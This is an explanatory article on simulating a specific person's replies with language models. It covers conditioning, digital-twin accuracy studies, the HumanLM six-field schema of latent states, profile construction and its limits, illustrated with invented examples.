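# Simulating an individual's replies with language models by specifying beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and communication style

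## What does it mean to simulate one particular person's reply?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to each word that could come next, picking one, and repeating. Simulating a person's reply means having the model write what one real individual, the target person, would say in a particular situation, such as commenting on a news video, answering an email, or responding to a chatbot that has just misread a request. The model that writes as this person is the simulator. The profile is what the simulator has in advance about the person, such as their age, interests, values and writing habits, and it stays the same from one occasion to the next. The context is the post, message or conversation the person is replying to. Researchers judge the result by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the target person said or would say.

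No simulator can reproduce a person's replies perfectly, because people change some of their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. The share of answers that stay the same is the person's test-retest agreement, which serves as a practical ceiling on any simulator's accuracy.

### Why a description changes the reply

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives the probability of the next word (or piece of a word) given everything before it. Changing the earlier text therefore changes which words are likely to follow. Adding text to steer what follows is called conditioning, and all the methods described here are based on it. Andreas gives an example with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The prompt described a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum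 chamber, with a spectator called Pat. When the prompt said Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and then added that this was incorrect.

A model learns to simulate individuals from training text written by real people with different beliefs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the rest of a web forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short documents from three kinds of author: one believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. The documents weren't labeled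 by author, but a simple classifier reading the network's internal state halfway through a document identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type documents, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it could write like an author who did. Andreas grants that real models do this less cleanly.

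Developers train chatbots further to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, which probably makes it harder for them to reply as a blunt or bored stranger would. *OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models playing the role of a user tend to overestimate how often people act, write overly optimistic remarks, and make different users resemble one average user.

### One person, a group, or anyone at all

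"User simulation" covers several different tasks. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses their common core as P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), the probability of the next utterance given the conversation so far and a description Ψ of the speaker. The survey sorts the field by what Ψ contains. An empty Ψ gives a generic user, and a handful of attributes, such as "20-year-old programmer", gives a type of person. Naming someone covered in the model's training data, as in "Mark Zuckerberg at 20", gives role play. Individual simulation uses one person's own history of chats and documents. Researchers often call the result a digital twin, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines as a model built from one individual's real responses and meant to answer new questions as that person would.

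A simulator can reproduce a group's average opinion without accurately predicting what each member would say. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support a new bus lane. A simulator that produces 60 supporters gets the average exactly right, but if it assigns those answers at random, it will match only about 52 people's actual views. Answering "yes" for everybody would match 60 without using any information about individuals.

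Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling simulated answers across people leaves the average, and any average effect, unchanged. They found something close to this in real data. Their digital twins simulated 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice sways the answer, the wording shifted human answers by 0.761 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.941, which looks like a fair replication. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between each person and their twin was 0.003. Across 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028. In one experiment, the twins got the direction of the average effect wrong but tracked individuals better than in any other, with a correlation of 0.260. These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini,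 a small and by now old model. In a second study with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues found some improvements, but these did not reliably reduce the need for human answers.

A larger test on the same pool of people found a less bleak but still weak result. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between people and their twins. They also measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no personal information. An accuracy figure for individual simulation is therefore hard to interpret without the score a generic answer would get. *HugAgent* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can move from predicting the average to predicting the individual. A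 model has to infer one person's stance from what is on record about them, and then predict how new information would shift it.

### Ways to describe a person

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that the description is a neglected bottleneck. Where it lacks something relevant, the simulator fills the gap with assumptions, and the assumptions tend towards a generic user. The main kinds of description are these:

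- Demographic attributes, such as age, education, income and political party. They are cheap to collect, but they give only indirect cues about behaviour and invite stereotypes.
- A goal or agenda. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, described a simulated caller by a goal (a central bar serving beer, plus its name, address and phone number) and a stack of things still to say. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, "No, beer please!" goes on top of the stack, and the caller's answer about price waits its turn.
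- A written profile, a passage of ordinary prose about someone's interests, values and way of writing. Often another language model writes it from the person's earlier posts.
- An interview transcript, which the simulator reads whole. The best-known collection holds two-hour interviews with 1,052 people.
- Training on past replies. Here the information about how people write goes into the model's internal numbers and need not appear in the prompt.
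- Explicit latent states. A latent state is a short written description of what the person believes, wants, values, feels or intends in a given context. Nobody observes it directly, so the simulator has to infer it.

Latent states predate today's language models. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, a follow-up to the work of Schatzmann and colleagues, already describes the goal and agenda as a compact model of the user's "state of mind". The states can now be free text. A method that uses them needs a schema, a fixed set of fields with a definition for each. The central example is HumanLM, a simulator from Stanford University. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) chose six fields for it: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication style.

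The kinds can be combined, and most systems that write states also use a profile. A profile stays the same, while a state depends on the situation. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, give the example of a city office that tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. Someone who dismisses the city's text as another automated message may still leave immediately if a neighbour comes to the door. A profile leads to the same prediction for every version of the alert, either that none will work, if the profile includes the words "distrusts authorities", or that all will, if it doesn't.

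### The two-step formula

With states in the picture, a simulator produces a reply in two steps. It works out what the person's state of mind is likely to be in this context, and then what someone in that state would say. The probability of a given reply is the probability of each possible state times the probability of the reply in that state, added up over all the states:

P(reply | profile, context) = Σ over states of P(states | profile, context) × P(reply | states, profile, context)

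or, with y for the reply, p for the profile, x for the context and s for the states,

P(y | p, x) = Σₛ P(s | p, x) × P(y | s, p, x).

The left side is the quantity to estimate, which is how likely this person is to say this thing in this context. The first factor on the right covers inference about the person's mind. The second covers how the person expresses what is in their mind, and it also depends on their profile because two equally angry people still write differently.

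Suppose, with invented numbers, that a distrustful resident who gets the flood alert is either dismissive ("this is just another automated message") or alarmed ("the danger is real"). The resident answers "I'm staying home" with probability 0.9 if dismissive and 0.1 if alarmed. If the alert is a text from the city that leaves the resident dismissive with probability 0.8, the probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it comes from a neighbour at the door and the probability of being dismissive is only 0.2, the probability of that answer falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The resident's profile is the same in both cases, and only the first factor, the probability of each state, changes.

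When states are written as free text, there are too many possible states to compute the sum exactly. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in mathematics and coding, where the hidden variable is the model's written working. The simulator doesn't need this sum to write a reply, because it can sample one state and then a reply given that state. The sum matters in training, when we want to know how probable the model made the reply the person actually wrote.

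Several groups use versions of this formula. Andreas proposes that beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces an utterance. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two factors for people talking to a chatbot, with the conversation so far as the only input. Chen and colleagues, who simulate users of a short-video platform, write the state as depending only on the user's history, and the reply as depending on the state and the current scenario. Taken literally, this means the current scenario can't change the user's state, though in practice their model receives the scenario before it generates any text.

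The formula is an identity of probability theory that holds for any simulator and any choice of states, so it adds no information about the person. Harry and Feng argue that if the extra step reads only a fixed profile and the situation, the output still depends only on those two things. They propose storing several identities for each person, such as parent or employee, and letting the situation select one. In their own tests, though, the signal specific to each person was near zero for every system, including theirs.

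So the case for the split has to be that it makes the task easier to learn and to check. Wu and colleagues note that the same person may write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next while disagreeing equally both times, which makes the disagreement a steadier target than the words. The split also helps locate errors, because each state, such as stance or emotion, can get its own score, while a single score for the whole reply doesn't show which one was wrong. A person can also read the states and object to them. Letting a model think before it answers doesn't seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues compared open-weight Qwen3 models with and without their built-in reasoning and found nearly identical scores at simulating users. The reasoning was mostly generic justifications and guesses, with little about the user's state of mind.

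### Training and scoring

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its reply. In most of these systems, the latent states appear in this trace. A developer can get a trace by asking for it in the prompt, or can train the model to write better ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows a model a context and the real reply, and adjusts its parameters to make each successive word of that reply more probable. This teaches tone well, but Wu and colleagues argue that it also rewards the wrong things, so a model may learn that someone likes emojis and miss what the person is objecting to. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not they share any wording with the real reply.

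The scorer is usually a judge model, a second language model used in place of a human rater. It compares the simulated reply with what the target person wrote and rates how well the key points match, from 0 to 1. This rating is the response alignment score. A state alignment score does the same for a single field, such as stance. Judge models are fast and cheap enough to score many thousands of attempts, but their ratings are subjective, as a human rater's are. Naous and colleagues caution that an outside judge's view of a conversation may correlate poorly with the view of the user who took part in it.

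### What simulators are for

The oldest use of simulated users is to train and test other software. Schatzmann and colleagues had no recorded conversations for training their telephone-style tourist information system, so they trained it on up to 60,000 dialogues with a simulated caller. The caller didn't represent any particular person, and the researchers set its behaviour by hand. Forty people then tried the system, and 145 of their 160 dialogues ended with a correct recommendation. Developers now train and test AI assistants in much the same way, using language models as the simulated users. Naous and colleagues also have the simulated user rate the assistant, which removes the need for a separate judge during training. A generic user is adequate for much of this work, but Mehri and colleagues warn that assistants trained on too narrow a range of simulated users cope badly with people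 outside that range.

Companies and researchers also pilot surveys, products and public messages on simulated people, and some propose to skip real respondents entirely. How many respondents twins can save depends on how closely each twin's answers track those of the person it simulates. According to Wang and colleagues, when researchers add any number of twin answers to a human sample to estimate an average, the variance of the estimate falls by at most the square of the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. At a correlation of 0.20, that is 4%, about the same reduction as recruiting 4% more people.

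Other uses are rehearsing a difficult conversation and training clinicians on simulated patients. A trainee clinician needs a believable patient, and it hardly matters whether that patient exists. But someone practising how to ask their manager for a raise needs a simulator that answers as that manager would. A convincing simulation that answers differently could leave them worse prepared than no rehearsal.

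## What do the six fields describe, and why these six?

Wu and colleagues illustrate HumanLM with a sarcastic comment on cuts to fire service funding after a wildfire. They identify three states in it: empathy towards the victims, disagreement with the policy, and sarcastic criticism as the way of expressing that disagreement. Suppose the comment reads, "Those poor families. But think of all the money we saved on firefighters." This wording is invented, as are the belief, goal and value entries added below.

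### The six fields in one comment

HumanLM writes its states in a fixed format with one slot for each field. The prompt defines the fields as follows:

- A belief is a general assumption about how people, relationships or the world work. It can't be about one event, and it can't be advice or a claim about what ought to happen. One example in the prompt is "people don't change unless they're forced to". For the wildfire comment, the entry could be "governments pay for prevention only after a disaster".
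- A goal is what the person is trying to do with the comment, such as offering support, asking for more help or making fun of the poster. Here it could be "make fun of the officials who cut the budget".
- A value is what the person thinks should matter, as opposed to what is true. The prompt's examples include "fairness matters more than efficiency". Here it could be "public safety matters more than saving money".
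- A stance is how far the person agrees or disagrees with a target that the context names, such as a claim or a policy. "Strongly disagrees" isn't enough without the target, so the entry here is "strongly disagrees with cutting fire service funding".
- An emotion needs a kind, an intensity and a target. One entry can list several, for example "deep heartbreak for the wildfire victims; mild irritation at the government".
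- Communication covers the tone and how the person structures the message: whether they are direct, whether they give reasons, whether they answer or ask. It leaves out vocabulary and emojis. Here it is "opens with sympathy, then mocks the decision sarcastically without giving reasons".

An entry can be correct but have too little detail to be useful. Wu and colleagues give the example of two communication entries, "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm". A judge model that scores them separately may give both full marks, although the second is more accurate and describes the reply in more detail.

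### Changing one field at a time

One way to test a field is to change it alone and see whether the reply would change. Emotion easily passes this test. Wu and colleagues describe two people who disagree with the same policy, one outraged and the other worried. The outraged person might write "whoever signed this should resign", and the worried one "what happens in the next dry summer?" A simulator given only the stance would have no basis for choosing between these replies.

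Communication style also belongs among the six fields, because how someone expresses an opinion may change how the conversation goes. Someone who thinks a plan is bad can say so directly or write sarcastically, "well, what a promising start".

To illustrate the difference between value and stance, Wu and colleagues point out that someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. Two parents might both value honesty but disagree about whether to tell the child this. Perhaps one of them also values a child's sense of wonder, or believes that children work out the truth by themselves and don't mind. If so, the parents also differ in their values or beliefs, and "values honesty" was an incomplete entry. The example therefore shows that one value isn't enough to predict a stance, but leaves open whether a full list of values and beliefs would be.

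Belief is the hardest field to vary without changing the others. Suppose two people oppose the fire service cuts, but one thinks officials never listen and the other thinks they respond to good arguments. The first will probably mock and the second will probably explain, so their goals and communication styles differ as well as their beliefs. General beliefs seem to affect a reply mostly through the other fields. HumanLM's format has no links between fields to record this, although some later schemas do.

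### Where the fields come from

Wu and colleagues sort the fields into four aspects: cognitive (belief and goal), normative (value and stance), affective (emotion) and linguistic (communication). They cite older work for each. Overall, that work gives good reasons to keep the fields separate but weaker reasons to define them as the prompt does.

Belief and goal come from the belief-desire-intention model, a design for software agents that draws on the philosophy of practical reasoning. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, express it as a logic of possible worlds. A world is one way things might be, together with all the futures still open from there, which branch like a tree. An agent believes a statement φ if φ is true in every world the agent considers possible:

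BEL(φ) at time t ⇔ φ is true at t in all belief-accessible worlds.

A goal is likewise whatever is true in all the worlds the agent wants. These must include a version of every world the agent considers possible, with only the wanted branches left, so the agent can't have a goal it considers unachievable. They may also include other worlds, such as one where dental fillings don't hurt, so someone who is certain that a filling will hurt can have the goal of getting it without having the goal of being in pain. Intentions narrow the worlds further, to the branches the agent has committed to following.

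There is a principled case for separating what someone believes from what they want, but HumanLM uses "belief" and "goal" differently from Rao and Georgeff. In their logic, "the council cut the budget last year" is an ordinary belief, which the agent can drop tomorrow, but HumanLM's prompt excludes it as too specific. What HumanLM calls a goal is also closer to an intention, because it concerns what this particular comment should do. Rao and Georgeff argue that intentions don't reduce to beliefs and goals. The writer of the wildfire comment, for example, may want the council to restore the funding but intend, for now, only to mock. HumanLM puts the want and the intention in one field. Rao and Georgeff were specifying rational agents, however, and didn't test whether people work this way.

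For the normative fields, Wu and colleagues cite sociolinguistics and positioning theory. In *Posicionamiento*, the Spanish translation of their 1990 article, Davies and Harré (2007) propose replacing the idea of a social role, which they consider too static, with that of a "position". People take up positions as they talk, and each position brings a way of seeing things and a set of rights. A remark can position both the speaker and the listener, even unintentionally. In one of their examples, a person takes a remark as condolence and answers as someone in grief, which positions the first speaker as offering condolences even if they didn't mean to.

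This supports the idea that a person's position depends on the conversation they are in. But agreement with a named target is only a small part of what Davies and Harré meant by a position. According to the University at Buffalo's *What is Positioning Theory?*, the theory also covers how people use words to claim rights for themselves and place duties on others. In the wildfire comment, the writer holds the officials responsible for the damage and claims the right to complain, but "Strongly disagrees with cutting fire service funding" includes neither. And because positions depend on what both sides say, a field that the simulator fills in before the reply can describe, at most, the position this person is trying to take.

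Emotion has its own field partly because of *Feeling and Thinking* (Zajonc, 1980). Zajonc concluded that feeling and thinking run on separate, partly independent systems, while most psychologists at the time thought people had to identify a thing before they could feel anything about it. He cited experiments in which people gave reliable like-or-dislike ratings of things they couldn't recognise as having seen before. If he's right, we can't work out how someone feels from a list of their beliefs.

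However, Zajonc wrote about liking and disliking, and explicitly excluded anger, guilt, shame and surprise. He described the earliest reaction as "gross and vague", and thought people might fear something without knowing what it is. In HumanLM, "vague unease" would not be a valid entry because it has no target. Wu and colleagues also cite work on appraisal, the evaluation of events that shapes emotions. That work is probably a better basis for emotions with names and targets.

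Zajonc suspected that people often choose the option they like and then collect reasons to justify the choice. Someone may oppose the fire service cuts simply because they dislike the government, and only afterwards come to believe that "governments pay for prevention only after a disaster". HumanLM can store both the stance and the belief, but it cannot record which came first.

The communication field comes from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, whose 1989 book *Speaking* describes the stages between having something to express and saying it aloud. *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use* (Levelt, 1993) summarises them. The speaker starts with an intention, chooses a speech act such as a request or a statement, selects the information that will convey the intention, and puts that information in order. Levelt calls this macroplanning. In microplanning, the speaker gives each piece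 of information a perspective, such as whether the mother gives the ice cream or the child receives it. The speaker retrieves words and builds sentences only after that. Somebody who wants the window closed may say "it is cold in here", and Levelt considers this kind of indirectness the norm.

Being sarcastic or blunt, and giving reasons or leaving them out, are largely matters of macroplanning, while vocabulary belongs to a later stage. This justifies a communication field that ignores word choice. But macroplanning also includes setting a goal and choosing which points to make. The entry on language production in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a speaker who wants to persuade a friend to see a film and chooses to mention the good reviews, the skilled lead actor and the fact that it is only showing this week. HumanLM has fields for the goal and the manner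 but none for the points, so two people whose fields are identical could argue for the film on different grounds.

Wu and colleagues also cite Levelt's book for the broader claim that all the fields are generally present when a person produces a reply, even if some barely show in the text. Levelt's 1993 summary doesn't support this for emotion. In it, he describes in detail how speakers plan content, but writes that nobody yet knew how this planning combines with the direct expression of feeling, such as through tone of voice.

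None of these works gives a list of six. Wu and colleagues compare HumanLM with models that differ in how they were built and trained, so their main results don't show whether five fields or eight would have done better. The list may also have changed during development, since the judge model's instructions still mention "target" as if it were another field. The six seem sensible for describing how people react to posts and articles, but other researchers could reasonably have chosen a different list.

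### Which fields belong to the moment?

Goal, stance and emotion clearly count as latent states if a latent state is one that depends on context. The wildfire commenter might be cheerful and helpful an hour later under a gardening video.

Belief and value are harder to classify. HumanLM's prompt includes the statement that a person's long-term beliefs and values usually change slowly, and it defines a belief as something that isn't about any particular event. A person should then have the same beliefs under every post, though different ones may matter each time. For example, someone may hold many general beliefs, but the one about governments and prevention is relevant to the wildfire story. On this reading, the simulator fills in the belief field by working out which of the person's stable beliefs are relevant to the current post. Wu and colleagues' user study fits this reading for values,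 since it asks participants which values are important "in this situation".

Communication is partly stable too. The profile has sections for values and communication style, so the simulator receives information related to two of the six fields in advance. The page for snap-stanford's *humanlm-opinion*, a published version of HumanLM trained on Reddit discussions, gives an example in which the owner of more than 400 bottles of perfume asks whether it's wrong to demand repayment from a niece who stole some. The simulator has to answer as a particular parent who likes exclamation marks and thinks relatives should earn their privileges.

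In the part of the reasoning trace shown there, the model lists accountability and boundaries as this parent's values and includes a note to use exclamation points and short sentences. It then predicts that the parent would side with the poster and want the niece to face consequences. Only this prediction depends on the post, since the model treats the values and style as already given. The punctuation is a surface detail that the communication field is supposed to leave out, and the excerpt contains no emotion with an intensity and a target. So HumanLM follows the six-field format more loosely when it writes a trace before a full reply, and the trace may not include every field.

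### Where belief, value and stance overlap

By definition, a belief is about what is true, a value about what should matter, and a stance about a target in the context, but the examples blur the line between beliefs and values. HumanLM's prompt lists "Loyalty is earned, not owed" as a belief, though what people owe each other is a question about how they should behave. The parent's profile on the snap-stanford page lists nearly the same idea, a preference for earned relationships over automatic family privileges, under values. Another of the values listed there starts with "Believes toxic traditions should not be perpetuated". The study participants had to state the "general beliefs or principles" behind their replies in the belief field, and many people's principles are values.

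Stance overlaps with both beliefs and values for a more basic reason, which is that its target can be a general claim. If a blog post argues that people never change unless forced to, agreeing with it is a stance with the same content as one of the prompt's example beliefs, in slightly different words. If the post argues that fairness matters more than efficiency, agreeing with it amounts to holding a value.

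The fields distinguish general statements from specific ones, and what is the case from what ought to be. General statements about what is the case go under belief, and general statements about what matters go under value. Specific judgements about what ought to happen, such as "the council shouldn't have cut the budget", usually fit under stance. Specific statements about what is the case, such as "the cuts delayed the rescue", have no field of their own. They can go under stance if somebody in the context has already made the claim, but no field fits them if the commenter thought of the claim independently.

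Wu and colleagues acknowledge that states may overlap in content, and that summarising them all could make a reply repetitive or inconsistent. Their simulator therefore selects which states to emphasise in its reasoning trace. This is probably good enough for writing a reply, because a repeated entry does little harm there.

It matters more when we want to count mistakes. Wu and colleagues treat a reply as a bag of states and define the error as the number of states that appear in only one of the two replies:

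error = Σⱼ | 1[sⱼ is in the simulated reply] − 1[sⱼ is in the real reply] |

Each bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it's false, so a state that is in both replies, or in neither, adds nothing. The formula only makes sense if the states are distinct, and Wu and colleagues require the similarity between any two of them to be no higher than a chosen threshold. Suppose a simulator misses both "public safety matters more than saving money" and "strongly disagrees with cutting fire service funding". These count as one state, and therefore one error, if the threshold is low, and as two if it is high. In practice, a judge model scores each field separately, and one misunderstanding about the person can lower the scores for belief, value and stance together, so three low scores may not mean three separate problems.

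### What the schema leaves out

Specific factual beliefs are the most obvious gap. Two people could share all six entries for the wildfire story while one thinks the cuts took effect before the fire and the other thinks they start next year. Only the first is likely to blame the cuts for the damage. The six fields also leave out other kinds of knowledge. *The Ability to Speak* (Levelt, 1995) has a diagram of how speakers prepare a message, which includes a model of the conversation so far, knowledge of the situation and general knowledge of the world. HumanLM gets the conversation from the context and a great deal of general knowledge from the underlying language model, but the target person may know much less than the model, or be wrong.

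The six fields also leave out memories. Someone who lost a house to an earlier fire would read the story differently, but the profile can include that loss only if the person mentioned it in the replies used to build the profile. Wu and colleagues use at most 20 of each person's earliest replies. The emotion field may record "deep heartbreak", but the simulator would need the memory itself to write "we lost our house in 2018 and nobody came".

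There is also no field for the relationship with the listener. This hardly matters for comments under a news video, since most of the readers are strangers. It matters a lot for the emails from the energy company Enron, on which Wu and colleagues also test HumanLM, because an employee might object to the same plan differently to a manager than to a colleague. The communication field can record the resulting style ("polite, hints at the problem") without the reason for it. Levelt notes that speakers also rely on what both sides already know, and that two people may need several turns to settle which newspaper one of them is talking about. Because of such shared knowledge, a reply that looks abrupt to an outsider may be clear to its recipient.

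Some fields also fit some situations badly. In Wu and colleagues' test of HumanLM on conversations with AI assistants, stance has the lowest state alignment score of the six fields, at 6.1 out of 100, compared with 8.9 to 13.3 for the others. On each of the other five datasets, stance is among the three highest-scoring fields. This is probably because someone who asks an assistant to shorten a paragraph isn't agreeing or disagreeing with anything, so the simulator has to invent a stance and the judge has to look for one. A field for what the person knows, or for what they found wrong with the last answer, would probably be more useful there.

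Finally, the schema has no way to represent a person who doesn't reply. The full probability of a comment has two parts:

P(comment) = P(the person replies at all) × P(this comment, given that they reply)

HumanLM estimates only the second, because every example in its data contains a reply. The news data has 6,117 videos, and the average user commented about four times. These users presumably watched some of the other videos without commenting, but nobody knows how many. Chen and colleagues found that leading models overestimate how often users act, which suggests that the missing part would be hard to add afterwards. A city that tested an announcement on residents simulated this way would get a comment from every one of them, including those who would have scrolled past.

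## How does a prompt get from a person's past writing to a new reply?

When someone does reply, simulating what they write takes six steps:

1. Collect replies the person has already written.
2. Summarise them in a profile.
3. Read the new context.
4. Write down the states the person is probably in.
5. Reconcile those states, by deciding which ones should shape the reply and how.
6. Write the reply.

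The first two steps happen once per person, and the other four for every new post. *EmoHarbor* (2026), which simulates people seeking emotional support, uses separate models for steps 4 and 6. One prompted model writes the person's view of the situation, their emotion and their goals, and a second turns these into a message. HumanLM runs the last three steps together when it's in use.

### From past replies to a profile

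Wu and colleagues use Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write each HumanLM profile from up to 20 of the person's earliest replies and the posts they answered. The profile then contains nothing from the later replies that the simulator has to predict, but it may be out of date. In the book review data, people wrote 192 reviews on average, so a typical profile covers only about the first tenth of what the person wrote.

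The profile has five parts: demographics, interests, values, communication, and statistics such as average reply length and frequent words. For demographics, Claude may use only what the person has said outright, and must write "NA" for everything else. It may not guess from the posts the person was answering. The only calculation it may do is to update the person's age. If someone wrote in 2019 that they were 34, and their last reply is from 2022, Claude adds three years.

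For interests, values and communication, Claude has to write 8 to 12 phrases each and support every phrase with a quotation from the person's replies. It can't answer "NA" for these categories, which is a problem for people who have written little. In the news data, the average person has about four comments totaling roughly a hundred words, from which Claude must produce at least 24 phrases. (Wu and colleagues also say they kept only people with at least 10 to 20 replies, depending on the dataset, which seems inconsistent with this average.) The quotations don't solve the problem, because they show only that the person wrote certain words. For example, someone who once wrote "finally, some common sense" under an article may end up with "values common sense in politics" in their profile.

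*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the opposite rules. Its profiles may not quote the person, and must have "unknown" wherever the evidence is weak. They may include values only if the person has stated them explicitly and repeatedly. They must leave out one-off opinions, passing emotions and the person's aims in a particular conversation, which belong in the latent states.

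The two rules on quotation make more sense given what else each simulator receives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put several of the person's past conversations in the prompt next to the profile, so the profile doesn't need to show how the person writes. HumanLM gets only the profile and the context, so unless the person has already spoken in the same thread, the quotations in the profile are its only samples of the person's writing.

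### An invented example

The person, post and replies below are invented to illustrate the procedure, and they aren't data. Dana comments on a town's online forum. Her profile, much shortened, reads:

- **Demographics:** occupation, bus driver ("nine years driving the 14"); everything else "NA".
- **Interests:** local transport ("the 14 is late because of the roadworks").
- **Values:** practical fixes before big plans ("fix the heating first"); respect for front-line staff ("don't take it out on the woman at the desk").
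- **Communication:** short sentences, no greeting; pointed questions ("and who's paying for that?").
- **Statistics:** 25 words per reply on average.

Somebody posts: "The library will close on Saturdays from March and open late on Wednesdays instead. About time. It's half empty at weekends." The simulator fills in the six fields:

- **Belief:** "people who plan services rarely use them"
- **Goal:** "make the poster think about who loses out"
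- **Value:** "public services should be open when working people are free"
- **Stance:** "strongly disagrees with closing the library on Saturdays"
- **Emotion:** "moderate irritation at the council"
- **Communication:** "blunt, makes one point from personal experience, then asks a question"

It then writes: "Half empty isn't empty. Saturday's the only day I'm not driving. Did anyone at the council ask people who work shifts?"

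Values and communication appear in both the profile and the states, but with different meanings. The profile's values summarise what Dana cared about in earlier discussions, while the value state is the simulator's estimate of what matters to her about the library. That value isn't listed in her profile, so the simulator had to infer it, perhaps from her job. Similarly, the profile describes how Dana usually writes, and the communication state describes how she'll approach this one reply.

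If only the stance changes, to "somewhat agrees with closing the library on Saturdays", and the other five fields stay the same, the reply might be: "Fine by me, I drive most Saturdays and a late Wednesday's more use. But some people only get weekends. Did anyone at the council ask them?" Dana is still blunt and irritated at the council, and still wants the poster to think about who loses out. The reply also still fits Dana's value, since late opening on Wednesdays suits some working people too.

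If we change only the emotion, to "deep sadness about losing Saturdays at the library", she might write, "Half empty isn't empty. Saturday's my day off and I've spent it in there for years. Where am I supposed to go now?" Her position is the same as in the first reply, but she now asks about her own loss instead of making an accusation.

If only the communication changes, to "gentle, concedes the poster's point, then gives reasons", the reply gets longer: "It is quiet at weekends, I'll give you that. But Saturday's the only day I'm not driving, and there must be others on shifts who can't do Wednesdays either. The council should have thought of them." This conflicts with Dana's profile, which lists short sentences and pointed questions. The state should probably take precedence because it describes this occasion, but the reply can keep her usual vocabulary and punctuation.

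The example also shows a weakness of the method. The profile doesn't include which days Dana works, but its communication field specified personal experience, so the simulator made some up. When the stance changed, it made up the opposite, so at least one of the replies is false, although both sound like her.

### Why the reply isn't a list of the states

A simulator that simply wrote out Dana's states would produce a reply that hardly anyone would write, such as "People who plan services rarely use them. Public services should be open when working people are free. I strongly disagree with closing the library on Saturdays and am moderately irritated at the council."

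Part of the problem is that the value and the stance overlap, so the reply makes nearly the same objection twice. States can also conflict. Dana respects front-line staff, and closing on Saturdays would give the librarians their weekends back. If the simulator added this respect as a second value, the reply would have to weigh the two values or leave one out. Wu and colleagues allow for this in their prompt for replies, which describes conflicting thoughts and hidden considerations as normal and instructs the simulator to recognise them privately and choose a sensible path.

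Some states also affect the reply more than others. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the reasoning trace contains support for the poster, a concern for personal boundaries, and a manner that is "concise and empathetic but firm". The reply is short, supports the poster and is mostly about boundaries. A different post might call for two sentences of sympathy and nothing about principles. The trace can also include notes on what to open with and what to keep brief.

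People also leave a lot unsaid. Dana never states her belief about planners in her first reply, though her question at the end hints at it. *EmoHarbor* handles this with two memories. The simulated person's memory includes their inner states, while the supporter's has only the messages both sides can see. If the person is ashamed of something and doesn't mention it, the supporter has to infer it from those messages and may miss it.

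People sometimes mention a fact only late in a conversation. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese lawyer who asked a chatbot for help with promotional videos. The lawyer criticised the first scripts, complained about clients who want free advice, and only in the last message mentioned having helped a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages. A profile that a model wrote in one pass listed this case as background, and Liu and colleagues expect that a simulator with that profile would mention it in its first message.

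Their solution is to test the profile and revise it:

1. A simulator with the current profile talks to a model playing the assistant, which has the original conversation as a guide.
2. Another model compares the simulated conversation with the real one and writes a critique.
3. The same model rewrites the profile, and the cycle starts again.

After two rounds, the lawyer's profile listed the wage case as something to hold back until the fourth of five stages. Across the test data, the method reduced perplexity, a measure of how improbable the real text is under a model, from 77.86 to 73.12. That gain is modest, and it may overstate how well the method works for new conversations. Liu and colleagues make a separate profile from each conversation, so the revised profile is partly a summary of that conversation. It would help little in predicting what the lawyer says next month about something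 else.

### Where the states come from

So far the simulator has inferred the states, but the person can also report them, or a developer can set them by hand.

Only the person has direct access to what they felt or wanted, so nobody else can check their account. In Wu and colleagues' user study, 111 participants replied to a Reddit post and then filled in the six fields for their own reply, with at least ten words in each. The main risk is that people explain themselves after the fact. Someone who has just written an angry comment may reread it and report the principle it seems to express, whether or not they had that principle in mind. The ten-word minimum also forces someone who felt nothing in particular to come up with an emotion. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and some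 chose "neutral" for posts with clearly emotional wording. These users may have labelled carelessly, or they may really have felt little.

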